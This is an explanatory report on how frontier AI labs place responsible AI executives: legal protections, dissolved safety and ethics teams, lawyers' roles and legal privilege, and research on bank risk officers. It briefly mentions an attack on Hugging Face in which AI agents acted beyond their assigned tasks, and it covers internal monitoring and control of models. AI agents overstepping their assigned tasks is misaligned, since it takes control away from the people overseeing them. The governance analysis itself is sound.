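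The Code has much less on job security. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include independence for risk staff, anonymous surveys about whether they feel able to speak up, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. These are indicators, so a company could lack one without breaking the Code. A chief executive can also dismiss the monitoring executive without the board's approval.

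California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) offers individual employees more. Its governance rules are general. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, choose which governance practices to describe in their safety frameworks. They don't have to appoint a responsible AI executive or give anyone a direct line to the board.

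The whistleblower rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer must let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company. It must also give the person who reported a concern monthly updates and its officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The quarterly summaries give an employee an indirect route to the board even if her manager wants her to keep quiet.

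The rules protect an employee only if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The rules would not protect an executive who objects to a speech product that misrecognizes Black users' speech. San Francisco Public Press called the threshold high and noted that a panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

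An older California law fills part of the gap. It forbids retaliation against employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government agency or to someone with authority over them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so violating a framework may now also violate the law. On that reading, an executive has some legal protection if she tells her manager that a launch would violate the framework, but probably none if she objects that the framework itself is too weak.

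Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, but Microsoft did not. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes each company's promise to monitor its models and "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and problems are fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will receive reports from both the team and the outside assessor.

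If the companies do this properly, safety staff will have a route to directors who don't work for the company. But "empower" could mean anything from granting a veto to sending updates. The quoted commitments don't cover who appoints the team's leader, sets her pay or can dismiss her. The accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an evaluator that suits it.

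| Rule and post | Answers to | Pay | Dismissal | Route to the board | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, data protection officer | Highest management | No penalty for doing the job | Not for doing the job | Not guaranteed | None that conflict |
| Federal Reserve, chief risk officer | Chief executive and risk committee | Must allow objective assessment | No specific rule | Reports at least quarterly | Risk function must be independent |
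| OCC, chief risk executive | Chief executive | Board approves | Board approves | Unrestricted | No boss from a front line unit |
| EU Code, monitoring executive | Company decides | No firm rule | No firm rule | Not guaranteed | Not research or product |
| SB 53, covered employee | Company decides | No retaliation for protected reports | No retaliation for protected reports | Quarterly summaries of anonymous reports | No rule |
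| White House accord, internal team | Company decides | No rule | No rule | Reports to an independent committee | No rule |

None of the AI rules gives a responsible AI executive protection specific to her post. SB 53 can protect her as a whistleblower, but she has no comparable protection for giving an unwelcome opinion about an ordinary product. A company could protect her by resolving that only the board may remove her, and a candidate with other job offers could ask for that before she signs.

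A large bank must have a chief risk officer, and many organisations must have a data protection officer, so they can replace the person but can't abolish the post. But no law requires a company to have a vice president of responsible AI or a team reporting to one.

### Teams that companies cut, moved or dissolved

Several large developers have reorganised teams of this kind since 2020. The table gives the best-known cases.

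| Date | Company and team | People | What happened | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 and February 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | Two co-leads | Both left and the team got new management | One resigned; the other broke conduct and security rules |
| March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | 7, down from about 30 in 2020 | Laid off | More staff work on responsible AI elsewhere in the company |
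| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | No official figure | Split between two technical units | The work can grow more easily |
| January 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | About 30 | Most moved to trust and safety | To strengthen and expand the work |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | No official figure | Absorbed by other research teams | Closer integration with research |
| May 2025 | Meta, product risk reviewers | Up to 90% of reviews | Plan to automate | Only low-risk decisions |
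| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | 6 or 7 | Reassigned | Routine reorganisation |

Journalists report cuts more often than slow hiring, so the list can't show how common cuts are, though it does show how differently such changes work.

Google's Ethical AI research group survived but lost its two leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying, and Google told her it accepted her resignation. She says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper left out relevant research and didn't meet Google's standard for publication. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 after she searched her work account for evidence of how Gebru had been treated. It accused her of copying confidential documents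 out of the company.

Outsiders can't settle every fact in that dispute, but the arrangement was poor whoever was right. Google was developing large language models, and its own managers decided whether its ethics researchers could publish criticism of them. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google planned to double its AI ethics staff to 200. Adding staff under the same managers would not have made the team more independent.

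Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to products. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and shrank to seven in an October 2022 reorganisation, when Microsoft moved most of its members into product teams. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told staff at the time that Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft laid off the remaining seven in March 2023, while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company.

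Seven people out of 10,000 is no evidence of a campaign against ethics. Montgomery's remarks are better evidence of the motive for the earlier move, because he was talking about speed to colleagues and had no need to impress the public.

In 2023, Meta transferred most of its Responsible AI team to its generative AI unit and the others to AI infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*, which drew on a report by The Information. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the staff in generative AI would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. The team had already been through several shake-ups.

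Two years later Meta began to replace reviewers with software. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said people would still handle new and complex questions and that it was automating only low-risk decisions. Internal documents seen by NPR showed it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had laid off more than 100 people from its risk review department.

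Meta's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission requires it to assess privacy risks, so it kept the assessments but shifted work from human reviewers to software. Software may well be more consistent than tired reviewers across hundreds of minor features. But the product team fills in the questionnaire, as with Microsoft's screening questions, and a human reviewer is more likely to notice an incomplete answer.

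OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to explain and promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. When Platformer reported in February 2026 that the team was gone, the company said its six or seven members were doing similar work elsewhere. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. This was probably the least serious loss in the table, because the team tested no models and blocked no releases. Its name made it sound more important, which is a good reason to check what a team did before judging how serious its loss is.

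### The promise of 20% of computing power

OpenAI's Superalignment team was a much bigger loss. The company announced the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led alignment research. Its goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

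Researchers at a frontier lab compete for computing power as other employees compete for budgets, so the promise appeared to be a credible sign of commitment. But its wording could be read in more than one way. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in July 2023. On a generous reading, the team would get 20 units every year. If OpenAI instead spread the 20 units over the four years, the team would get 5 a year. Because the promise covered only capacity secured by July 2023, the team's share would also shrink as the company grew. If total capacity reached 300 units, 20 units would be about 7% of it and 5 units less than 2%.

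Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that it never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work but left in August 2024 for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined.

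OpenAI could argue that it promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the Superalignment team, and that it had until July 2027 to use it through other teams. To check this, an outsider would need a yearly figure for the computing power used on alignment research, and the original announcement didn't commit the company to publishing one. The EU Code would help only a little, because signatories describe the resources they gave the teams that evaluate each model, and Superalignment was mainly a research team.

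A better promise would state a number of chip-hours or a percentage of each year's total, define which work counts, and require an auditor to confirm the result to the board. It would also apply to whichever team does the work, so that a reorganisation couldn't end it.

### Embedding or abolition

Most of these companies argued in their defence that responsible AI works better when its staff sit with the people who build the products. This argument has considerable merit. A specialist on the product team hears about a feature early in its design, when it is still easy to change. Reviewers in a separate office may see it much later and not understand it well enough to suggest a practical fix. A separate team also lets engineers treat safety as someone else's job. Microsoft's champions are a sensible use of the idea.

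But embedded specialists usually take on their new manager's targets. They also find it harder to compare products, so they may mistake a fault shared by several products for unrelated minor problems. When the company cuts costs, each manager can drop one specialist, and the programme can end without anyone deciding to end it.

The OCC, a US bank regulator, expects front line units to assess and manage the risks of their own work, and separate risk staff to check them. The EU Code likewise separates the executives who run research and products from the one who monitors them. If a company moves its specialists into product teams, the important question is who remains outside those teams to check their work.

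A board member or journalist can look for several signs that a company has embedded a team and not abolished it:

- The company can say how many of the people who moved still spend most of their time on the work a year later.
- Someone outside the product teams has inherited any power the old team had to review or delay a release.
- The team's reviews, tests or research papers continue at about the same rate, and outsiders can still see them.
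- Someone other than the product manager helps to decide the specialists' appraisals and pay.
- A person of similar seniority replaces the team's leader.

Google's Responsible Innovation team is one of the better cases by these signs. It checked projects against Google's AI principles, and most of its members moved to trust and safety, another department that handles risk across products. WIRED reported that the team's founder, Jen Gennai, had left her role that month, so a journalist could ask who inherited her authority.

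Meta's Responsible AI staff went mainly to the unit that built the company's generative models. That may have improved the models, but a bank regulator wouldn't accept those staff as an independent check on the unit's work. OpenAI's Superalignment team does badly because it lost both its leaders and nobody outside the company could track whether it received the resources it was promised. Microsoft's transfer of Ethics and Society staff into product teams in 2022 was embedding, at least at first, but the company abolished the team when it laid off the last seven members.

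Critics of the 2023 layoffs often leave out that Microsoft's central programme grew during the same period. Ten weeks after the layoffs, Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI and said it would pay for more in the next financial year. In May 2024 it reported over 400. The last seven members of Ethics and Society would have made up about 2% of the 2023 total.

The workload grew too. By May 2023, Microsoft had completed roughly 600 reviews of sensitive uses since 2019, almost 150 of them in the previous 11 months. It completed more than 450 in the year to June 2026, nearly triple the earlier yearly rate. If the number of reviewers grew more slowly, each case got less of their time, though better tools or simpler cases may have compensated.

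These figures don't show that Microsoft replaced what it cut. The Office of Responsible AI writes rules and reviews difficult cases, whereas Ethics and Society had helped designers apply the rules to products, and former members told Platformer that its loss left a gap. Crampton wrote in May 2023 that 129 of the nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI full time. A director who wants to know whether the programme is growing should ask each year how many people work on it full time, broken down by policy, testing and product work, and how many of them report to someone with a launch target.

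## What lawyers and policy specialists bring, and what they lack

Lawyers and policy specialists hold many responsible AI posts, and critics often take this as a sign that companies care more about reputation than safety. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The gravest risks of frontier models are technical.
2. Law and policy work trains people to limit a company's liability and shape its regulation, not to reduce technical risks.
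3. A company that wanted to reduce those risks would put someone with technical training in charge.
4. So a company that appoints a lawyer or policy specialist is mainly trying to look responsible.

There is some truth in each premise, but how much depends on the job, and news reports often merge three quite different ones.

### A reviewer, a general counsel and a policy chief

A lawyer who runs internal reviews decides which company rules apply to a product and whether its developers have followed them. Christina Montgomery did this at IBM as chief privacy and trust officer. In Futurum Group's *The Six Five Insider with Christina Montgomery*, she described her task as building "an operational infrastructure and an AI ethics board" around the company's principles.

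A general counsel is the company's chief lawyer, who advises managers on legal risk and defends the company against lawsuits. A policy chief deals with governments. A general counsel, a policy chief and a responsible AI executive would normally respond differently to an alarming test result.

| Job | Likely response to an alarming test result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who runs internal reviews | Ask for changes, or object to the release | Christina Montgomery, formerly at IBM |
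| General counsel | Advise on the company's legal duties and exposure | Tom Lue, in his earlier post at DeepMind |
| Policy chief | Prepare to explain it to officials, if anyone tells her about it | Tino Cuéllar at Anthropic |

One person can hold several of these jobs. Lue was both general counsel and head of governance at DeepMind, according to Stanford University, before he took on his current legal, policy and safety teams. Mayer Brown's *Leadership in the Law* (2025) confirms that he had his current title in September 2025. Montgomery also served as IBM's acting head of government affairs, according to NACD's *Christina Montgomery*. She left in May 2025 for General Motors, where she is both chief privacy and trust officer and assistant general counsel. Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM’s Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025) reported that IBM would not say whether it planned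 to replace her.

### Whether the gravest risks are technical

Measuring the risks takes technical skill. A biologist has to judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, and a law degree doesn't prepare someone to do that.

Someone must also decide how much risk to accept and who may overrule whom, and several failures at frontier labs were failures of procedure or drafting. Microsoft skipped a formally required review when it tested GPT-4 in India. A competent contracts lawyer would have worded OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power more precisely. But better drafting would hardly have contained the agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

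Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, thinks the largest long-run risk is political. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate with them. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, and data centres could supply the revenue, ordinary people would lose their bargaining power even if they kept the vote. Someone trained in political theory or constitutional law may be better equipped for that problem than an engineer. A policy specialist has an interest in ranking political risks first, though Ball also acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack showed agents acting beyond their assigned tasks.

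### Whether lawyers only limit liability

Limiting liability is a large part of a general counsel's job but a smaller part of a reviewer's. Investigators are supposed to find out what a company's own employees did wrong. Mike Jackson, Microsoft's head of AI governance, previously held executive posts in regulatory compliance and global investigations, according to FOSI.

Fear of liability can also make products safer, because the surest way to avoid paying for an injury is to prevent it. It works less well when victims can't prove what harmed them, or when the damage is more than the company could pay. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most about $1 trillion, whether the disaster it causes costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion. A lawyer who considered only liability would therefore underestimate the catastrophes that frontier safety staff worry about most.

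Policy specialists can push for stricter rules as well as looser ones. Business Standard reported that a 2025 study Cuéllar co-led helped shape SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but the law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the endorsement exposed the company to little financial risk.

### Whether a careful company would choose an engineer

A lawyer can lead a responsible AI programme if someone with technical training also has real authority, just as a hospital can have a chief executive who isn't a doctor if doctors decide who is fit for surgery. According to IBM, Montgomery co-chaired its ethics board with Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who was the company's global leader for AI ethics. OpenAI put Dylan Scandinaro, who has a technical background, in charge of preparedness four months before it announced Ball's appointment.

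The executive's profession is therefore weak evidence of the company's motive. The critics' argument is strongest against a company whose only senior responsible AI executive is a lawyer with no technical staff. At other companies, an outsider should find out who the lawyer's technical counterpart is and what happens when the two disagree.

### What legal training adds

One of IBM's principles is that AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it. Engineers can't test a product against a sentence like that. A lawyer would ask who has to do what, by when, what record would show they did it, and who can grant exceptions. For software that screens job applications, the resulting rule might require a named recruiter to read each application before the company rejects it, and the software to log the recruiter's decision so that an auditor can check it.

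Lawyers also know why it's useful to have a signed record. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2025 account of Sam Altman's dismissal, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice. A rule that such advice counts only in writing would have prevented the confusion.

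A lawyer can also see how a new law changes the legal effect of a company's existing documents. Under SB 53, the word "will" in a safety framework might now create a legal duty where "may" would not. She could use that knowledge to make the company keep its promises, or she could replace "will" with "may" in the next draft. Comparing successive versions of the framework would show which she had done.

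Google DeepMind seems to want lawyers who understand the technology. In an advert for a regulatory counsel, copied on the job board Daybook, it asks for a licence to practise law and two years of work with research and product teams on the technical details of AI models.

Lawyers may have more influence over a chief executive than other reviewers do, because few executives will ignore a general counsel who says a launch is illegal. But lawyers may not have that influence when a launch is legal but dangerous, and much of what frontier models do falls into that category because the law is so new.

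### Relying on engineers for the estimates

Suppose a model failed in all 50 of its attempts to break into a practice network. A lawyer reading the test report may take this as a clean result without realizing that, if the attempts were independent, a model with a true success rate of nearly 6% would still fail all 50 about one time in 20. That rate would matter a great deal once customers had run the model thousands of times. The lawyer would also need to know whether the testers had given the model suitable tools and enough time.

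She doesn't have to do the calculation herself, but if nobody on her staff can do it, she has to rely on an explanation from the team whose product she is reviewing.

### How legal privilege can hide a risk finding

Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer secret, even from a court, when their purpose is to seek or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that it can cover what ordinary employees tell their company's lawyers. The justification is that people will be frank with a lawyer only if their words can't be used against them. This can help safety, because an engineer may admit to a lawyer a mistake that she would hide from her manager.

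Privilege can also keep a dangerous finding from outsiders. If a tester finds that a model gives workable help with making a nerve agent and emails the head of product, someone who later sues the company can usually obtain the email. But if the general counsel commissioned the test to advise on the company's legal duties, the company can claim privilege over the tester's report. If a court agrees, the person suing won't see the report, and regulators and journalists probably won't either. The privilege belongs to the company, so neither the tester nor the lawyer can waive it.

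The facts themselves are not privileged, so an opposing lawyer can question the tester under oath about what the model did. But the lawyer has to know that the tester exists and what to ask.

Companies also can't make a document privileged just by copying a lawyer into an email. When a document has both a legal and a business purpose, many American courts ask which was the main one. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., used a looser test for an internal investigation at the defence contractor KBR, under which legal advice need only be one of the significant purposes. A company could more easily keep a safety investigation confidential under that test. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice refused to extend privilege to in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations.

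A company loses attorney-client privilege if it used the lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., applied that exception to Meta, finding that its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block findings about harm to teenagers. Meta replied that these were routine discussions with lawyers and that nobody had destroyed any research.

Lawyers understandably discourage careless writing, because a joke or an early guess can look damning in court. But engineers need records to fix problems, and directors need warnings in writing. In its antitrust case against Google, the US Justice Department accused the company of teaching employees to add lawyers to sensitive emails so that it could claim privilege. The judge declined to punish Google for it, but wrote in 2024 that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail.

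At a sensible company, safety staff commission tests and file the results as ordinary business records, and lawyers write their advice in separate documents. A director or job candidate can ask who commissions the red team's reports and whether staff have to mark them as privileged.

### Whom the lawyer serves

Under American professional rules, a company's lawyer represents the organisation, not its chief executive. If the lawyer knows of law-breaking that is likely to harm the company substantially, the American Bar Association's model rules generally require her to report it to a higher authority in the company, if necessary the board. A reviewer who isn't a lawyer usually has no such duty.

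But a lab's lawyer represents the lab, not the public. The model rules let a lawyer reveal confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, allows this only to prevent a criminal act likely to have that result, so the exception would not cover a reckless but lawful release. The state's older whistleblower law also doesn't protect employees who breach lawyer-client confidentiality. A lawyer at a frontier lab may therefore be less free to warn outsiders than an engineer at the same lab.

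These limits apply to what she learns as the company's lawyer. An executive who once practised law but now manages reviews is in a different position. A company that gives one person both jobs should therefore state in writing whether she is acting as its lawyer or as a manager when she reviews a model.

### Whether compliance should be separate from the legal department

Compliance officers have argued for decades about whether they should work for the general counsel. In 2003 Senator Charles Grassley criticised Tenet Healthcare, an American hospital company, for letting one person be both general counsel and chief compliance officer, which he considered an obvious conflict of interest. When Pfizer settled charges of illegal drug marketing in 2009, it agreed that its compliance chief would not be subordinate to its general counsel. The US health department's inspector general still advises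 health companies to keep the two functions apart.

A compliance officer looks for misconduct, and a general counsel defends the company against accusations of it. Someone who does both jobs may have to prepare the defence against her own findings.

Ben Heineman, formerly General Electric's general counsel, opposed the split. He argued that most compliance questions are also legal questions, so two separate chiefs would duplicate work and compete for authority. He also thought a strong general counsel could get more done than a compliance officer with less standing. The US Justice Department doesn't prescribe either arrangement, but in its guidance it instructs prosecutors to ask where compliance staff sit within the company and how independent they are.

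Jackson at Microsoft and Lue at Google DeepMind each run both legal and governance work, which the health inspector general would advise against. That doesn't show either does the job badly, and their staff are at least outside the product teams. But the case for separation is stronger for frontier safety than for most compliance work, because the findings the public most needs are often those that would hurt the company most in a lawsuit. A small company that can't afford two departments could at least let its chief reviewer take findings to the board without going through the general counsel.

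### Cuéllar's move from overseer to employee

Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August 2026. According to Anthropic, he leads its work on policy, international engagement and government relations, and reports to its president, Daniela Amodei. The announcement gives him no part in testing models or approving releases.

Anthropic had a clear commercial need for him because it was in dispute with the Pentagon and an export control order had temporarily stopped it from selling its best models to foreigners. The company openly described the post as government relations, so the charge of ethics washing doesn't fit, but the appointment isn't evidence about its internal safety.

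Cuéllar probably had more formal power over Anthropic's safety in his previous role, as one of four trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, than he has as an executive. The Trust is meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Its trustees appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors and can remove the ones they appoint, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. Cuéllar had been a trustee since January, when Anthropic (2026) said he would return to Stanford University in July to run a research centre and a scholarship programme.

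A trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Nothing suggests this influenced Cuéllar, who stepped down from the trust to take the job. But the other trustees now know they could make the same move. A rule barring trustees from paid work at Anthropic for, say, two years after they leave would remove most of the temptation, though it might deter some good candidates.

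The trustees' independence matters a great deal because they act only through the directors they choose. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's share prospectus gives the trustees no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined the trust in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, so it now has a member with scientific training.

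### Ball's freedom to disagree

Ball joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026 after working as a White House adviser and at a think tank. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, called him a "policy operator" and linked the hire to OpenAI's plans to go public.

Ball's job is broader than lobbying. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he wrote that his small team would cover catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, effects on jobs, and relations between labs and governments. It would draft legislative proposals and work on OpenAI's internal governance with the Preparedness team and the lawyers. He reports to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer and former general counsel. Ball doesn't claim any power over releases.

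Ball is unusually free to speak. He can publish under his own name without OpenAI's approval, and he says he would not have taken the job otherwise. Kwon told Axios that the company would be better for having Ball "pressure-test and shape our thinking". At Harvard in October, Ball criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

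But Ball also listed subjects on which he might have to stay silent, including lawsuits, future product releases and other confidential plans. An outsider judging OpenAI's safety would most want his frank opinion on those subjects. His freedom to speak is useful in public debate, but it can't replace a reviewer's power to object inside the company.

His mix of roles also makes his opinions harder to interpret. In July, after Ball commented on American restrictions on Chinese AI models, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, wrote that he wasn't sure whether Ball was "confessing to a regulatory capture strategy", in which an industry steers the rules to its own advantage, or making a prediction. The Western Journal's *Pentagon Official Calls Ex-White House AI Architect 'Village Idiot'* quotes the remark. It doesn't prove anything about Ball's motives, but Ball's employer, OpenAI, would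 gain if American companies avoided Chinese models, so readers can't easily separate his views from the company's interests.

Ball's work on internal governance would be easier to credit if OpenAI named a rule his team wrote or a decision it changed. The next version of the Preparedness Framework is a natural place to look for one.

### When a legal background helps and when it harms

A legal background is most useful when the company already has good technical evidence but lacks rules for acting on it. The executive can then set deadlines, assign duties and make sure someone signs each decision. She needs engineers who report to her, and she needs test results to stay outside the legal department's confidential files. It also helps if someone else defends the company in court.

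A legal background can also do harm when the main uncertainty is what a model can do and the lawyer controls who investigates that question. She may limit the tests to what the law requires, or keep the results in a privileged memo. The risk is greatest when the company faces a lawsuit over the same product, because any frank finding could help the other side.

A board member interviewing a lawyer for the post could ask her to describe a product she opposed even though it was legal. A good answer would include whom she told, whether she put her objection in writing and what happened to the launch.

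## What research shows about the effects of such appointments

There are too few frontier labs, and their responsible AI posts are too new, for anyone to measure reliably whether these appointments make AI safer. Researchers have more data on older posts. Hundreds of companies have employed chief risk officers, sustainability officers or diversity managers, and researchers could measure later outcomes such as a bank's losses or the number of women in management.

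### Chief risk officers at banks

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied American companies that owned banks between 1995 and 2010. They scored each company every year on how strong and independent its risk management was. A company scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive's, and if its risk committee was experienced and met often. Companies with higher scores later had lower tail risk, meaning smaller losses in their worst periods, and earned more on their assets. Those that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

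An earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), covered the 74 largest listed companies. In that sample, the high scorers held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded derivatives less. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan.)

The study's main weakness is that companies chose their own risk management. A cautious board may pay its risk officer well and also avoid bad loans, in which case the board's caution explains both.

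Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared share returns and return on equity at up to 372 American banks during the 2007–08 crisis, controlling for differences such as board size and the chief executive's shareholding. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive did significantly better. The usual signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had no clear link to performance or were linked to worse results.

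The result covers one crisis and measures shareholder returns. A bank can protect its shareholders while harming its borrowers, so better returns are only indirect evidence of care.

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that large American banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex and untested derivatives. The study followed banks' derivatives holdings from 1995 to 2010, with a sample of 157 banks according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017).

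One explanation is that bank risk officers redefined their job. The American Sociological Association quotes Kim Pernell as saying that they "rebranded themselves". They aimed for the highest profit within the permitted limits instead of keeping risk low, and came to see the banks' safety margins as money that shareholders could be earning. Derivatives helped them take a bank up to those limits.

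The other explanation is licensing, in which people feel freer to behave badly after doing something virtuous. Pernell told the University of Toronto that a senior risk post signalled to other managers that someone else was handling risk, so they had less reason to police themselves.

This study also leaves cause and effect unclear, because a bank that was planning to trade more derivatives might have hired a risk officer for that reason. Holding derivatives isn't the same as losing money on them, since banks also use them as insurance.

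### How the bank studies fit together

These findings can all be true because Pernell and colleagues studied whether a bank had a chief risk officer, while the other two studies measured how strong the risk function was or whom the officer answered to. In a hypothetical group of 20 banks, ten have no risk officer and hold $10 billion of derivatives each. Eight have an officer who answers to the chief executive and thinks mainly about profit, and they hold $20 billion each. The last two have a strong, independent officer and hold $8 billion each. The ten banks with officers hold $17.6 billion on average, so having an officer is associated with holding more derivatives, even though the two banks with strong, independent officers hold the least.

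The real figures may not follow this pattern, and the studies measured different outcomes. Still, the example shows why an outsider can't learn from a study of job titles what a powerful officer would do.

Other research suggests that the systems around the officer matter too. *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance*, by Baugh, Ege and Yust, used data from 2005 to 2017 and found that banks that disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls later took more risk, performed worse and were more likely to suffer large losses. *Risk governance* studied American bank owners after regulators intervened. It found that performance improved at those whose boards adopted risk appetite practices, which set out how much risk the company will accept. The closest equivalent at a frontier lab is a published threshold for dangerous capabilities.

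### Sustainability officers and diversity managers

Bank risk officers mainly protect their own banks. Chief sustainability officers are more like responsible AI executives, because much of the harm they are supposed to prevent falls on people outside the company.

Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*, analysed S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2014. They found that companies with a sustainability officer did more that counted as socially responsible and less that counted as irresponsible. They had predicted that the officer would draw managers' attention more to harmful conduct than to good works, and the results largely supported this. Both relationships were stronger in industries with a record of causing harm and at companies whose board had a sustainability committee.

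The committee result agrees with the bank evidence on access to the board. But research on corporate responsibility relies on ratings, which partly reflect what companies disclose. Sustainability officers often oversee that disclosure, so some of the improvement in ratings may come from better reporting.

The best evidence on assigning responsibility comes from diversity programmes. In *Best practices or best guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly used federal workforce data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They compared the make-up of management before and after each workplace adopted any of seven practices, including diversity training, mentoring and appointing diversity staff.

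Training managers to be less biased was among the least effective practices for diversifying management. Making specific people responsible for results worked best, whether through an affirmative action plan, a committee or full-time staff. After a workplace appointed full-time diversity staff, the odds that a manager was a white woman, a black woman or a black man rose by roughly 11% to 14%, depending on the group. These gains are modest. If black women held 10% of management jobs, a 13% rise in the odds would bring them to about 11.2%. Training also worked better where someone was responsible for results, so a company that trains thousands of engineers in responsible AI may get more from the courses if a named manager is responsible for what they achieve.

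DCI Consulting called this "hard evidence" for responsibility structures. It is better evidence than a simple comparison of companies because it compares each workplace with itself over time. But an employer may appoint diversity staff just as it becomes serious about promoting women, in which case it would have promoted more of them even without the appointment.

### Why companies that appoint may differ from the start

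All these studies face a selection problem because companies that create such a post may already differ from those that don't. Selection can mislead in either direction, as it does with burglar alarms. Some people buy an alarm after a burglary, which makes alarms look useless because they are more common on dangerous streets. Others buy one because they are careful and also lock their windows, which makes alarms look more effective than they are.

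Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad* that chief executives consider their industry's conduct when deciding whether to appoint a sustainability officer. More responsible behavior by rivals can prompt an appointment because a chief executive sees it as a threat in the competition for public approval. Misconduct by rivals can also prompt one, as a way to stand apart from them.

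*Out of character* (2020), a study of Fortune 500 companies, found that other companies were more likely to copy a new corporate responsibility post when a conservative chief executive had created it. A plausible reason is that the decision surprised them. Other chief executives can attribute the decision to personal conviction when it comes from a leader known for liberal views, but they may think a conservative has seen a business case.

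Suppose a lab appoints a vice president of responsible AI just after a scandal and then has fewer incidents. The executive may have helped, but the scandal would have made everyone more careful anyway. If incidents rise instead, the cause may be a more capable model, which was the reason the lab appointed her.

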